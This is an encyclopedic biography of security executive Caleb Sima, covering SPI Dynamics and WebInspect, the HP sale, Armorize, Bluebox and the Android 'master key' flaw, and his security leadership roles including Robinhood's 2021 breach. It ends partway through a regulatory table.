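# Caleb Sima: career from SPI Dynamics to the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative

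## Early security work and SPI Dynamics, 1996–2007

Caleb Sima is an American security entrepreneur and executive. He co-founded SPI Dynamics, an early maker of software that scans websites for security flaws, and later held senior security jobs at Capital One, Databricks and Robinhood, according to Podchaser's summary of a podcast interview with him. In July 2023 he became chair of the AI Safety Initiative at the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body that publishes security guidance.

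### Breaking into websites with permission

A web application, such as an online bank or shop, is a program that people use through a browser. The browser sends the company's server a request containing what the user typed or clicked. The program on the server then creates a page, usually by looking something up in a database, and sends it back.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. In web applications, the flaw is often in how the program handles unexpected input, such as something other than an account number in a field meant for one. A firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic, offers little protection because a bank that wants customers to reach its website has to let web requests through. In Prince's *HP Shores Up Security with Purchase, Portfolio* (2007), the Forrester analyst Chenxi Wang cited a US government figure that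 92 percent of newly found vulnerabilities were in applications of all kinds, including non-web ones, rather than in networks or operating systems.

One way to find such flaws is a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. The tester reports how the break-in worked so the owner can fix the flaw, ideally before a criminal finds it. Sima did this work for a living in the late 1990s, when most of it was done by hand.

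### Security First and the X-Force

The main account of Sima's early career is his own, in Sramana Mitra's seven-part interview *Child Entrepreneur Caleb Sima* (2010). Sima, who never finished high school, was sixteen when Security First, an online bank in Atlanta, hired him as a "security administrative assistant". The bank had opened in October 1995 as the first internet-only bank in the United States. At the job interview Sima talked about ways around firewalls, zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws not yet known to the software's maker) and "sniffing" (reading data as it crosses a network). In 1998 Royal Bank of Canada bought the banking business, and the software business continued as S1 Corporation, a supplier of online banking systems. A press release from SPI Dynamics (2007) dates Sima's start in security to 1996 and gives his S1 job the more senior title of security engineer, with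 the task of testing software for banks.

Another Atlanta company, Internet Security Systems (ISS), came to sell him RealSecure. The Georgia Tech Alumni Magazine (1999) described it as the industry's first software-only intrusion-detection system, a program that watches for signs of an attack. ISS's revenue grew from about $200,000 in 1995 to $4.6 million a year later. Sima told Mitra that he found so many ways to bypass RealSecure that "it was not even funny".

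He later joined ISS himself, on its research and development team, the X-Force. Company biographies credit him with creating "the first pen testing team" there, presumably meaning ISS's first, and with building up its security assessment business for large companies. He has said he was earning $130,000 a year at nineteen.

### A product for BellSouth

The idea for a company came from a customer. Someone Sima calls "the head of Bell South", the regional telephone company, told him that BellSouth would buy a product that automated his website tests and could be run in-house. Sima already had ideas about how to automate them. At a security conference he then ran into Wade Malone, a friend from Security First who was starting a business around financial fraud. They compared plans, and Malone decided that Sima's was better. Malone also knew about business, which Sima says he himself did not. They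 founded SPI Dynamics in early 2000 with a third friend, Brian Christian. Malone held the largest share and Christian the smallest; Sima told Mitra that the split was 50/40/10.

They had no product yet, so they sold penetration tests, and their first client was S1. (Sima describes S1 as an online bank, though Royal Bank of Canada had by then acquired the bank itself.) Sima attacked the website and found a way to download customers' account details, transactions and credit card numbers. An outsider could take a customer's data only while a customer service representative had that customer's account open on screen. Sima had an account himself, so he phoned a representative and used the call to break in. When he reported this, S1 decided to fix everything within 24 hours. Denis Hurst, the S1 vice president who worked on the repairs with him, was so impressed by the work that he began helping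 SPI write its software part-time, and later became its first full-time developer.

The timing was poor because the dot-com bubble had just burst. Sima's first-year salary was $16,000. He lived on credit cards and sold his sports car, and Malone washed houses for extra money, while the consulting income went to developers and contractors. SPI made the first sale of its product, WebInspect, in 2001. A former technical recruiter who sold part-time for SPI cold-called the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Iowa, which bought it over the phone for $5,000. BellSouth became the second customer two years later, in SPI's first six-figure deal.

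SPI's website scanner, WebInspect, could help attackers as well as site owners, and the company faced that problem almost at once. In December 2001 a user complained on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security flaws, that the trial version was reporting back which sites he scanned, and that the licence agreement did not mention it. Sima, SPI's chief technology officer, replied the next day in *SpiDynamics WebInspect* (2001), confirming that trial copies sent SPI the user's key, the time and the network address of the target. He wrote that SPI did this to cut off anyone scanning a site without authorisation, that only trial keys worked this way, and that SPI made no effort to hide the check. The last claim overstated SPI's openness, since the welcome e-mail he quoted as proof mentioned that the software needed an internet connection "to authenticate" but did not mention the targets.

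By Sima's account, SPI had seven or eight people and an office in a rough part of Atlanta by 2003. During one thirty-day stretch it sold nothing, and employees chipped in to cover the rent. Then demand picked up, a competitor began to attract attention, and Sima concluded that the company needed outside money and what he called "a real CEO".

The founders first raised money from private investors, one of whom put in $50,000. Atlanta's venture capital firms were harder to persuade. Sima told Mitra that their money came from manufacturing and oil, and that they understood the point only when he broke into a large commerce website in front of them. One firm signed the papers on a Friday and was due to wire the funds on Monday. Before the transfer, the founders met their incoming chief executive at a baseball game, where Sima shouted at Christian for not answering his phone. The investors then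 pulled out, leaving the founders with a $130,000 legal bill.

SPI eventually raised $11 million over two rounds and hired Brian Cohen to run the company. Cohen had founded the firewall maker Technologic and led it from 1992 to 1999, according to SC Magazine's *Steelbox Networks names former SPI Dynamics leader new CEO*. It is less clear when the money arrived. BounceWatch's *SPI Dynamics*, a company database entry and not a strong source, lists a first round of $2.5 million in January 2002. H.I.G. Capital's 2010 biography of Cohen includes 2003 in the years of fast growth under his leadership. Sima probably remembers the lean period as a year or so later than it was.

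### How a web application scanner works

In 2000, network scanners worked from lists of known flaws, such as a flaw in a certain version of a mail server. A company's own web application was not on any list because nobody else ran it, so eWeek's *AppScan Rethinks Application Security* says the idea of scanning such applications automatically at first seemed "ridiculous". AppScan, a scanner from the rival firm Sanctum, could scan them because HTML, the language of web pages, labels every link, form and input box, which lets software discover what an unfamiliar application accepts. Attacks also fall into a handful of classes that work in much the same way from one site to the next.

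WebInspect relied on the same two facts. It first crawled the site, opening the home page, noting every link and form, and following the links to repeat the process until it had a map of the site. It then audited the site by sending test inputs to each place on the map that accepted input, and checked the responses for any that a sound application would not give. *SPI Dynamics' WebInspect 6.1*, a Computer Weekly review of a mid-2000s version, put the number of individual checks at more than 30,000.

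SQL injection, one of the oldest classes of attack, shows why the responses matter. Take a shop with a page that lists goods by category. A customer clicks on "lamps", and the program pastes that word into a query written in SQL, the standard language for questioning databases:

`SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE category = 'lamps'`

The quotation marks show the database where the customer's word begins and ends. Now the scanner asks for two strange categories, one after the other:

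`lamps' AND '1'='1`

`lamps' AND '1'='2`

A well-built program looks up each of these as a category name, finds no match, and returns an empty list both times. A badly built one pastes them straight into the query. The first input then asks for items where the category is lamps and 1 equals 1, which is true for every lamp, so the usual page comes back. The second requires that 1 equal 2, which is never true, so the list comes back empty. The scanner can use that difference to detect that user input has become part of the query. No data has been lost at this point, but an attacker could use the same flaw to retrieve customer records. The standard repair is to send the query and the user's input to the database separately, so that the input cannot become part of the query.

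Scanners can raise false alarms (false positives), which waste the tester's time, and miss real flaws (false negatives), which is worse because nobody notices. In CRN's *Upstart Makes Case For Proactive Security*, Sima put the false positive rate of WebInspect 6.0 at "close to zero". The figure came from the product's seller, and a low false positive rate does not show how many flaws a scanner misses.

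Dick Mackey, a security consultant, was less enthusiastic about scanners in general in CRN's *Web Application Scanners Ferret Out Security Flaws*, a report on WebInspect 3.0, which sold for $4,995 per server. He considered scanners very useful but thought they typically caught the more obvious, "mechanical" vulnerabilities. Sima's own break-in at S1 is a fair example of a less obvious one. It depended on a call to the help desk, which a crawler cannot make, and on a staff member having the right account open.

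### What WebInspect 7 changed

By 2007 this design no longer suited the web. SPI announced WebInspect 7 on 30 January that year and began selling it on 14 February. The new version used a new architecture called Phoenix, which had taken three years to build.

Older scanners finished crawling a whole site before they began the audit. In InternetNews' *Caleb Sima, CTO, SPI Dynamics* (2007), Sima said that crawling even a small site had once taken about an hour and now took two or three, during which the tester had nothing to do. WebInspect 7 audited each page as soon as the crawler reached it, so the tester could verify the first finding and try to get further into the site while the scan continued. Erik Peterson, SPI's head of product management, said in *SPI Lets 'Phoenix' Fly For Web Security* (2007) that auditing during the crawl and running several scans at once might cut scan times by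 half or more.

The harder problem was JavaScript, the language of programs that run inside the browser. On older sites, every link was in the HTML that the server sent. Sites built with AJAX, a set of techniques then spreading quickly, use JavaScript to fetch data in the background and update parts of the page without loading a new one. A crawler that only reads HTML finds code instead of a link and can't reach the content behind it. The scanner has to run the code as a browser would and follow the resulting requests. WebInspect 6 had contained a JavaScript engine "in a rudimentary form", as Sima put it, but SPI had designed the engine for Phoenix, and WebInspect 7 could make proper use of it.

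The fix for logins was more modest. When WebInspect 7 reached a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated software, it paused so a person could solve it, then continued.

In its sales pitch, SPI admitted that existing scanners, including its own, were based on designs from 2000 and missed newer flaws. The claims for the replacement also came from SPI, before the product went on sale.

### SPI, AppScan and the question of who was first

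In 2007, Sima told InternetNews that SPI's main competitor, Watchfire, "copies a lot." He said SPI had been first with a Windows product, its technology and its method of auditing web applications, and that everyone else had copied the approach of crawling and then auditing.

The dates weigh against his main claim. Watchfire's scanner was AppScan, which it had acquired by buying Sanctum in 2004. In Loschiavo's *Web application testing tools* (2000), a member of a penetration testers' mailing list recommended AppScan to a colleague on 10 October 2000, warning that "it ain't cheap" and adding that he was filling in the paperwork for a demonstration copy. SPI had started writing its product that same year and did not sell one until 2001. AppScan had also worked by crawling through entire applications since its first release, according to eWeek's *Sanctum Puts Web Apps to Tougher Tests*, a review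 of version 4.0.

SPI did not necessarily copy Sanctum. Sima had been testing websites by hand for years, and crawling a site before attacking it is a fairly natural way to automate that work. The narrower claim about Windows may also be true, since the 2000 message does not mention which operating system AppScan needed. The AppScan of 2000 has no bearing on SPI's claim for Phoenix. In SPI Dynamics' *SPI Releases WebInspect 7.0*, Sima called the company the first to offer a new scanning architecture designed for the newer, script-heavy web.

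### The sale to HP

IBM announced its purchase of Watchfire on 6 June 2007, and Hewlett-Packard (HP) announced on 19 June that it would buy SPI Dynamics. HP had recently acquired Mercury Interactive, the leading seller of tools for testing whether business software works, and one of SPI's products already integrated with Mercury's. Jonathan Rende, an HP vice president, explained the purchase in InternetNews' *HP 'SPIs' Web Application Security* by saying that a vulnerability is a defect like any other and costs less to fix the sooner someone finds it.

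Sima told Tech Monitor that only 12 percent of SPI's customers used its tools early in development, although about half planned to. Most bought the website scanner for their security specialists.

Sima told Mitra that IBM and HP had both made low offers every year for three years. By his account, when SPI turned down IBM's last offer, IBM warned that it might buy SPI's competitor instead. HP heard of this and wanted to announce its own deal first, and that deadline gave SPI the leverage to get the price it wanted. HP in fact announced its deal thirteen days after IBM. At the time, HP denied that it was reacting to IBM and told Tech Monitor that talks had begun months earlier. The two accounts could both be partly right if IBM's move sped up a negotiation that was already under way.

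HP (2007) did not disclose the price. Sima later placed it between $100 million and $150 million. The research firm 451 Group estimated $135 million, on sales of $20 million over the preceding twelve months, in figures that appear in Daly's *Arms race M&A in application security*. Sima's revenue figure is higher, at close to $26 million, and it makes the deal look a good deal less expensive for HP:

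| Company and source of the sales figure | Estimated price | Annual sales | Price divided by sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPI Dynamics, 451 Group | $135m | $20m | 6.75 |
| SPI Dynamics, Sima | $135m | nearly $26m | about 5.2 |
| Watchfire, 451 Group | $140m | $30m | about 4.7 |

If the estimates are sound, HP paid more per dollar of sales than IBM did on either figure. Daly writes that both deals were above five times sales, which does not quite fit the Watchfire numbers printed beneath the text. The gap between $20 million and $26 million may come from measuring different twelve-month periods. Sima's recollection that Watchfire's revenue was "much less than ours" is harder to reconcile with 451 Group's estimates, which put Watchfire's revenue 50% higher than SPI's. He also told Mitra that SPI had been doubling its revenue every quarter, which would mean growing sixteenfold in a year. In the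 same answer he mentions doubling every year, which is more plausible for a company with $26 million in sales.

Accounts of the headcount also differ. Sima remembered 165 people, while HP and the press gave 140 when the deal was announced. How much the founders made is unknown because the 50/40/10 split dates from before the venture investors took their shares. HP completed the purchase in August 2007, and Sima became chief technologist of its Application Security Center.

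## HP, Armorize and Bluebox Security, 2007–2016

HP's Application Security Center sold SPI's scanning technology in several forms. WebInspect was for security specialists, QAInspect was for the quality assurance teams that test software before release, and DevInspect was for individual programmers, who could run it inside their coding tools. A fourth product, Assessment Management Platform, let a large company manage all of this testing together. In September 2009 HP announced it was dropping DevInspect, saying that it now wanted to serve whole development groups. Weak demand is another plausible reason, since few of SPI's customers had used its tools early in development.

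In May 2008 HP began offering the products as an online service. Until then customers had to install the scanner and have someone learn to run it, but now HP ran it on its own machines and customers used it over the internet. Website scanning suits this arrangement because a scanner can reach any public site from anywhere. A biography from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, credits Sima with having "spearheaded" the cloud service. The biography accompanies a cancelled talk from October 2009 but mentions a company he founded in 2012, so someone must have updated it later. Speakers often supply such biographies themselves.

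Sima left HP in March 2010. He told Mitra that HP "tends to do its own thing" with the technology it buys, that he no longer felt effective there, and that he was "a small company person".

### Armorize

Sima joined Armorize Technologies, a small company that the brothers Wayne and Matt Huang had started in Taipei around 2005. By his account, the founders approached him, and he came in as chief executive. He had the job by 26 May 2010, when *Armorize Website Security Alert Service Detects Drive-by Downloads* (Prince, 2010) reported on the company's push into the United States. Armorize had just moved its headquarters from Taiwan to Santa Clara, California.

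Its main product, HackAlert, scanned websites for signs that somebody had already broken in, whereas WebInspect looked for ways in. Sima complained to eWeek that companies spent a lot of money finding vulnerabilities but "no one really scans you to identify if you have been exploited".

An attacker who breaks into a popular site may add a few lines of hidden code without changing how the site looks. In what is called a drive-by download, the code exploits a flaw in a visitor's browser to install malware (malicious software) when the page opens, often without the visitor clicking on anything. The code can also arrive in an advertisement from another company's server, which leaves the site's own server clean and makes its owner even less likely to notice. Sima told Mitra that HackAlert checked its clients' sites from outside "every other minute" and alerted the owner if malware appeared.

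Wayne Huang explained the detection method in a blog post, Armorize (2013). Antivirus programs on a PC mostly compare files with patterns from known malware, because a PC has little computing power to spare for slower methods. Armorize used sandboxing, which opens the suspect page or file on an isolated machine and watches what it does. If opening a page installs a program, something is wrong, even if nobody has seen that program before. Sandboxing needs much more computing power, which a cloud service can supply. Huang was describing a platform that Armorize had spent the previous few years building, so the HackAlert that Sima was selling in 2010 may have been cruder.

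In August 2010, while Sima was there, Armorize reported that a tainted widget, a small add-on embedded in web pages, was spreading malware from hundreds of thousands of sites parked at the hosting company Network Solutions, according to the news site Krebs on Security. That December, HackAlert detected Google's advertising service DoubleClick serving a malicious banner, Prince (2010) reported in *Google DoubleClick Found Serving Malicious Ad*.

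The other line of business was source code analysis, sold under the name CodeSecure. A source code analyser reads a program and traces where a user's input can go, whereas a web scanner attacks the running site without seeing the code. Given a shop with an SQL injection flaw, the analyser would follow the category name from the browser into the database query and flag the line that pasted it in, so the programmer would know where to make the repair. It can also examine pages that a crawler never reaches, but it needs access to the code and can raise alarms about paths that no attacker could use.

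SecurityWeek's *Stealthy Mobile Security Startup Bluebox Launches With $9.5M Led by Andreessen Horowitz* reports that Sima "briefly" ran Armorize during 2010–2011. Wayne Huang, the chief technology officer in December 2010, was chief executive by August 2013, when the e-mail security company Proofpoint (2013) agreed to buy Armorize for about $25.0 million in cash. The sale closed on 6 September, so it came roughly two years after Sima left.

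Proofpoint had already used Armorize's technology for almost a year in its own product against targeted e-mail attacks, and its chief executive called the results "phenomenal". Bort's *Proofpoint Wants To Knock Out Hot Security Startup FireEye* describes the purchase as a move against a fast-growing rival. Proofpoint wanted the eight-year-old company's technology and researchers, but told investors that Armorize had "a limited set of customers and revenues" and that the purchase would add about $1.0 million to Proofpoint's adjusted loss for 2013. Sima can take some credit for Armorize's American launch, but it is hard to give him much for the sale.

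### Founding Bluebox

After Armorize, Sima became an entrepreneur in residence at Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Venture firms give this title to experienced founders who spend some months there working out what to start next, and the firm usually hopes to invest in it. Andreessen Horowitz did so in June 2012, when it led a $9.5 million funding round for Bluebox Security, with Sima as chief executive.

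His co-founder was Adam Ely, who had run security at Heroku, a Salesforce business unit. Dark Reading's *Bluebox, New Mobile Security Startup, Receives Funding* (2012) listed Andreas Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, and Brian Cohen, SPI's former chief executive, among the other investors. Bluebox took its name from the "blue box", a device that phone hackers of the 1960s used to make free calls.

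Employees had recently started reading work documents on their personal phones, and Bluebox wanted to solve the security problem this created for companies. The usual solution, mobile device management, gave employers control over the phone itself, which employees understandably disliked. Sima thought companies should protect the data instead. He kept the details of the product secret until February 2014, so Bluebox first became widely known for something other than its product.

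### The Android "master key" flaw

In July 2013 Bluebox announced that it had found a serious flaw in Android. Its chief technology officer, Jeff Forristal, also known by his hacker name, Rain Forest Puppy, discovered the flaw. Bluebox's website credited him with the first documented discovery of SQL injection, but eWeek's *Bluebox Raises $18 Million for Mobile Security* (2014) calls him one of the first researchers to discuss it.

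The flaw was in how Android checked an app's signature. An app is a package of files. Before publishing it, the developer computes a short digital fingerprint of each file and signs the fingerprints with a secret key. The phone computes the fingerprints again and compares them with the signed ones. If anyone has altered a file, its fingerprint no longer matches, and the phone should refuse to install the app. Android also uses the signature to decide whether an update comes from the same developer as the app already on the phone.

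A valid signature means that nobody has changed an app since the developer signed it, not that the app is harmless. Detecting changes matters because, IBM's *What does Android "master key" vulnerability and your morning coffee Drive Thru* explains, a common attack on Android is to take a trusted app, add malicious code and pass it on.

Linux Today's *Inside the Bluebox Android Master Key Vulnerability* traces the problem to the way Android verified package files, which are ZIP archives and can contain two files with the same name. When a package did, Android's signature check used one of the two files, but the phone ran the other. An attacker could therefore keep the developer's original file to pass the check and add a malicious file of the same name for the phone to run.

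"Master key" is a slightly misleading name for this, because there was no such key and the attacker didn't need the developer's key. SiliconANGLE (2013) nevertheless wrote of hackers "gaining possession of this key".

Bluebox said that the flaw could affect any Android device released in the previous four years, which it put at nearly 900 million devices and 99 percent of the market, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Master key makes 99% of Android devices vulnerable* (2013). These figures cover all devices with the flaw, whether or not anyone had attacked them. The total is close to the number of Android devices ever activated, so it probably includes some phones no longer in use. An attacker also had to get a tampered app onto the phone. The 99 percent is believable because the fault was in Android itself, in every version from 1.6 onward, although Bluebox sold mobile security and had good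 reason to prefer a large number.

According to Internet News' *Are You At Risk from the Bluebox Android Master Key Vulnerability?* (2013), Forristal privately reported the flaw to Google in February 2013, months before Bluebox announced it, and said that all of Google's Android partners had the code for a fix in March. Getting the fix onto people's phones took longer, because each manufacturer had to build it into an update for its own models and owners then had to install the update. Bluebox's announcement, which MajorGeeks reposted, warned that the availability of updates would vary widely.

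Forristal had planned to withhold the technical details until the Black Hat security conference that summer, but someone found a pending patch online first and used it to work out the flaw, as Fisher recounts in *Jeff Forristal on the Android Master-Key Vulnerability*. Attackers could therefore learn how the flaw worked while many phones still had it. A year and a half later, eWeek's *FakeID and MasterKey Still Pose Risks for Android* (2015) reported that some users were still at risk from this flaw and from Fake ID, a second flaw Forristal revealed in 2014. Fake ID let a malicious app impersonate a trusted one, such as Google Wallet.

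Sima told eWeek in January 2014 that news of the flaw had brought Bluebox a lot of press and inquiries but no new customers for the test version of its product, because the company had already chosen most of them. Bluebox had found the flaw during research for the product, but the product did not fix it.

### Protecting documents on phones

That same month Bluebox raised another $18 million, bringing its total to $27.5 million. The money was for sales and marketing, according to SecurityWeek's *Bluebox Security Raises $18 Million to Tackle Enterprise Mobile Threats*. The product came out on 19 February.

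In eWeek's *Bluebox Unveils Mobile App Security Offering* (2014), Sima described how Bluebox's product worked. After an employee installed the Bluebox app and logged in, it downloaded the apps the employer had chosen. These ran in a separate workspace on the phone, each with a thin blue border, and employees could add apps of their own choice. Inside the workspace, Bluebox software fetched the employer's rules from Bluebox's servers, encrypted documents as they moved in and out of each app, and checked for tampering. The employer could track individual documents and delete them remotely.

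The weak point was that an offline phone could not receive an order to delete anything. eWeek reports that the offline mode was also called "insecure mode", although it kept some protections. As a safeguard, an employer could set a time limit after which a phone that had not checked in would lose its access keys.

The launch release, which Dark Reading (2014) carried, quoted staff at two large companies. A Netflix vice president wrote that his team trusted Bluebox to protect its data. The security director of Zions Bank was more guarded, writing that the approach "could allow us to rethink" the bank's existing tools but not that the bank had bought it. Sima said that in such a crowded market much would depend on a clear message and on being able "to execute properly on sales".

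### A new chief executive and the sale to Lookout

Sima was still chief executive in May 2014, when Bluebox's website listed Ely as chief operating officer and Pam Kostka as vice president of marketing. Ely had become chief security officer by August 2015, and Kostka was chief executive by that November. It is unclear exactly when or why Sima handed over. Bluebox had a fairly large staff in 2014 for a company that had only just released its first product. Hinchliffe (2019) reported in *All Raise Hires Silicon Valley Vet Pam Kostka As First CEO* that, according to Kostka, the staff consisted of 53 men and one woman when she joined that year.

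The product changed too. Dark Reading's *Bluebox Security Introduces First Solution to Create Self-Defending Mobile Apps for Public* (2015) announced a version, due in December, for apps that companies publish for their customers. For example, a bank could add Bluebox's code to its banking app before putting it in the app stores, and the app would then encrypt its data and detect tampering on any phone it was installed on. Bluebox already sold similar protection for apps that companies built for their staff, so this expanded the business, though it was far from the original pitch about employees' documents.

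On 8 April 2016, about four months after that version was due, the mobile security company Lookout (2016) announced an agreement to buy Bluebox's "technology assets". Bluebox's development and marketing staff would join Lookout. Neither company disclosed the price.

Sima's Cloud Security Alliance profile describes both SPI and Bluebox as startups that were "acquired", by HP and Lookout respectively. The deals were probably quite different. HP bought a company with at least $20 million in annual sales, whereas Lookout described buying technology, which can let a buyer take the parts it wants and leave the rest of the company to its owners. The lack of a published price proves little on its own, because Lookout was privately held and private buyers often don't disclose what they paid. But Bluebox changed its chief executive, changed its product and then sold its assets within about two years,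 so its investors seem unlikely to have made much on their $27.5 million and may well have lost money.

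## Security leadership at Capital One, Databricks and Robinhood, 2016–2023

Sima spent most of his career before the sale of Bluebox selling security products and services to other companies. His next three jobs were at companies that buy them: the bank Capital One, the data company Databricks and the stock-trading app Robinhood. In *How to Hire and Retain a High-Performing Security Team* (2022), an episode of the Future of Application Security podcast from his Robinhood years, Sima discussed this as a move from "arms dealer to a soldier on the battlefield".

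A security chief's job differs from a security vendor's largely in what happens after someone finds a flaw. SPI's scanner gave customers a list of vulnerabilities, but they still had to work out which ones mattered, find the right programmers and get them to make the repairs. A security chief is responsible for all of that work. The chief also has to deal with whatever attackers try, including many risks that no scanner covers, while a vendor can choose one problem and build a product for it.

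### Capital One and Databricks

Security Ledger's *Into the AppSec Trenches with Robinhood CSO Caleb Sima* (2022) places Sima's jobs at Capital One and then Databricks after the 2016 sale of Bluebox. His biographies give no start date for either job. He had left Databricks by February 2021, so the two jobs together probably lasted less than five years.

Sima was a managing vice president of cybersecurity at Capital One, according to his biography for SecurityWeek's 2021 CISO Forum. SecurityWeek's *Robinhood Taps Caleb Sima to Lead Security* lists security engineering, architecture, the red team and vulnerability management among the areas he managed there. Security engineers build a company's protective tools, and architects design its systems so that one break-in does not open everything else. A red team attacks its own employer as a real intruder would, which is close to the penetration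 testing Sima did in the 1990s. Vulnerability management means tracking known flaws across the company and making sure someone fixes them. His title and the list suggest that he ran a large part of the bank's security but not all of it.

Sima built Databricks' security team "from the ground up", according to G5 Cyber Security's *Robinhood appoints Caleb Sima as CSO*. Databricks sells software that companies use to analyse large amounts of data and train machine learning models, so its security team has to protect customers' data as well as its own.

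Sources differ on Sima's title at Databricks. Vumetric's *Robinhood appoints Caleb Sima as CSO* (2021), a reposted news story, gives "VP of Information Security", as does Security Ledger. A later biography, from his time at the Cloud Security Alliance, gives "Security CTO" (chief technology officer). Vice president is the safer choice because it appears in reports from the weeks when he changed jobs, but he may also have held the other title at some point.

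Sima first became interested in machine learning at Databricks. In Chiodi's *The AI Episode*, a podcast interview, he recalled getting "caught up a little bit" in how the technology worked and how to make it do something productive. He then moved to Robinhood and never got the chance to study it properly.

### Joining Robinhood

Robinhood lets people trade shares and other investments on their phones without paying commission. Sima announced on LinkedIn that he was joining as chief security officer (CSO). SecurityWeek reported this around 23 February 2021, judging by Vumetric's repost, *Robinhood Taps Caleb Sima to Lead Security* (2021), and coverage of the company's own announcement followed in mid-March. Sima reported to Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's co-founder and chief executive, so he could take disagreements with other departments directly to the head of the company.

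SecurityWeek called it "a sensitive time" for Robinhood. On 28 January 2021, the company had stopped or limited customers' purchases of GameStop and several other fast-rising shares after the industry's clearing house demanded larger deposits from it, and lawsuits followed. Robinhood was also growing quickly, from about 13 million customer accounts in May 2020 to 22 million customers by October 2021.

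Sima's job at Robinhood covered security, privacy and safety, including telling customers how the company protected them. His Cloud Security Alliance profile also lists IT. He may have run IT for only part of his time there, because Robinhood (2021) announced a separate chief information officer, Cathy Southwick, in October 2021. A chief information officer usually runs a company's IT.

The same profile says that Sima helped build up Robinhood's security "as it grew from a $5.6 billion valuation to a $40 billion IPO". An IPO (initial public offering) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Neither number fits. Axios' *Robinhood raises $363 million* (2018) dates the $5.6 billion valuation to May 2018, almost three years before Sima joined. Shen's *On the back of a multimillion dollar round, Robinhood raises $320 million* (2020) reports a valuation of $8.6 billion in July 2020, and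 Silicon Republic reports one of more than $11 billion that August.

Robinhood went public on 29 July 2021 at $38 a share, which valued it at about $32 billion, according to Fortune's *Robinhood has become a cultural moment* (2021). Its value fell to around $29 billion by the end of the day, according to Morningstar's *Robinhood’s IPO fizzles as it faces regulatory scrutiny*. Sima had joined about five months before the IPO, when investors had last valued the company at a little over $11 billion. The $5.6 billion figure might be a mix-up, since Morningstar gives nearly the same figure for all the money Robinhood had raised by June 2021.

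The part of the claim about building up security is better supported. According to Future of Application Security's episode notes, the Robinhood team hired more than 100 security people in less than a year.

### Hiring people and letting fires burn

In that episode, Sima said that recruiting was a security chief's first priority and that handing it to someone else was "a recipe for disaster". He wanted managers to keep a steady supply of candidates and to measure how long each hire took. The time matters because good candidates have other offers. According to the episode notes, about 400,000 security jobs were unfilled.

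He also argued that a security team should treat the company's other departments as its customers. There is a practical case for this founder's view, since programmers have their own deadlines and good reason to avoid a security team that only tells them what they can't do. Unlike someone selling a product, though, a security chief sometimes has to insist.

His most debatable advice was about when it is "okay to let fires burn" and how to explain that choice to the company's other leaders. A security team always knows of more problems than it can fix. If it treats them all as urgent, a serious flaw may wait while people repair minor ones. Telling the other leaders gives them a chance to object or to pay for more staff. The danger is that the team postpones the wrong problem, and anyone who investigates afterwards will judge that choice with hindsight.

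When he joined, Sima said that "the safety and privacy of customers will be my singular focus". For a brokerage, a large part of that is preventing identity fraud, in which a criminal opens an account in somebody else's name or takes over an existing one. Security Ledger's notes to its December 2022 interview with him include the heading "Identity Fraud: The New Corporate Battleground", although the phrase is the programme's and not necessarily Sima's. A scanner like WebInspect is little help against such fraud, because a thief who logs in with a stolen password is using the website as its programmers intended.

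### The November 2021 breach

On the evening of 3 November 2021, an intruder got into Robinhood's customer support systems. Robinhood (2021) said five days later that the intruder had "socially engineered" a support employee by phone, tricking the employee into providing access. Two decades earlier, S1 had paid Sima to break into its systems, and he did so with the help of a call to customer service.

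The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* of January 2024 gives a much fuller account, and Robinhood admitted the facts in it. The intruder called the employee's personal phone at about 6:07 p.m., claiming to be from human resources. The call appeared to come from an internal Robinhood number, and the caller knew the name of the employee's supervisor and the non-public name of a company data system. The caller said this was part of an official investigation and persuaded the employee to install AnyDesk, a remote-control program, on a work laptop at 6:31. The intruder was connected for about four hours and used the employee's access to download a large file of personal data. The employee left the laptop unattended for part of that time.

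At 11:13 p.m. the employee called a general Robinhood number to report the problem but reached no one. The intruder was probably still connected, because the connection ended only when the employee restarted the laptop at 11:33. The employee then messaged a supervisor and the IT help desk, where a bot named "Halp" replied automatically. A relative downloaded the Robinhood app to look for a phone number. The employee filed a security ticket at 12:52 a.m. and got a call back three minutes later, an hour and 42 minutes after the first call.

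According to Robinhood, the intruder obtained:

- e-mail addresses for about five million people
- full names for a different group of about two million
- names, dates of birth and zip codes for about 310 people, with "more extensive account details" for about ten of them

An update on 16 November added that the list contained several thousand phone numbers. Robinhood believed that the intruder had obtained no Social Security, bank account or debit card numbers, and that no customer had lost money.

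BNN Bloomberg (2021) said the seven million people were roughly a third of Robinhood's customers. Their number did equal about a third of the customer count, but some were former customers and others had only started to open an account. In the Massachusetts part of the file, names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers were not linked to one another, which made the data less useful to a criminal. Robinhood still warned people there to expect phishing (fraudulent messages that try to trick the reader into giving something away).

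After Robinhood contained the break-in, the intruder demanded money. The company informed law enforcement, brought in the security firm Mandiant to help investigate, and began contacting the people affected. Robinhood did not say in its statement whether it paid. Sima, the only executive quoted in the statement, said that after "a diligent review" it was right to tell all of Robinhood's users.

### What the regulators found

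Massachusetts found two main weaknesses. Robinhood's rules required approval before anyone installed remote-access software, but the laptop did not block all unapproved programs. The company's plan also said that a security incident "should be easy for any individual to report", but the employee could not quickly find out how to report one.

Training was a smaller issue. The employee had already taken a course on social engineering for customer service staff. The 2021 security course, which covered phone scams and faked caller numbers, came out two days before the attack, and staff had until 12 November to finish it. Blocking the software would probably have helped more than training, since it would have worked even after the caller fooled the employee, though a determined caller might still have asked for something else, such as a password.

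Robinhood's executives had received a briefing on social engineering before the breach, and the US government's cybersecurity agency had listed AnyDesk as a high-risk vulnerability in June 2020. The order does not name Sima.

On 13 January 2025 two Robinhood brokerage companies settled a wider case with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for $45 million. The findings listed in Robinhood's annual report for 2024 included a failure "to adequately address known risks posed by a vulnerability related to remote access" for more than four months, from at least 28 June 2021 until the day of the breach. They also included inadequate policies for detecting and preventing identity theft in customer accounts.

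FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, fined the same two companies $26 million in March 2025. It found that they had failed to detect, investigate or report cases in which hackers took over customers' accounts. One of them had also opened thousands of accounts without properly checking who the customers were. The companies neither admitted nor denied the charges.

Some of the conduct dates from before Sima's arrival:

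| Regulator and date | Security finding or subject | Period | Overlap with Sima's time as CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
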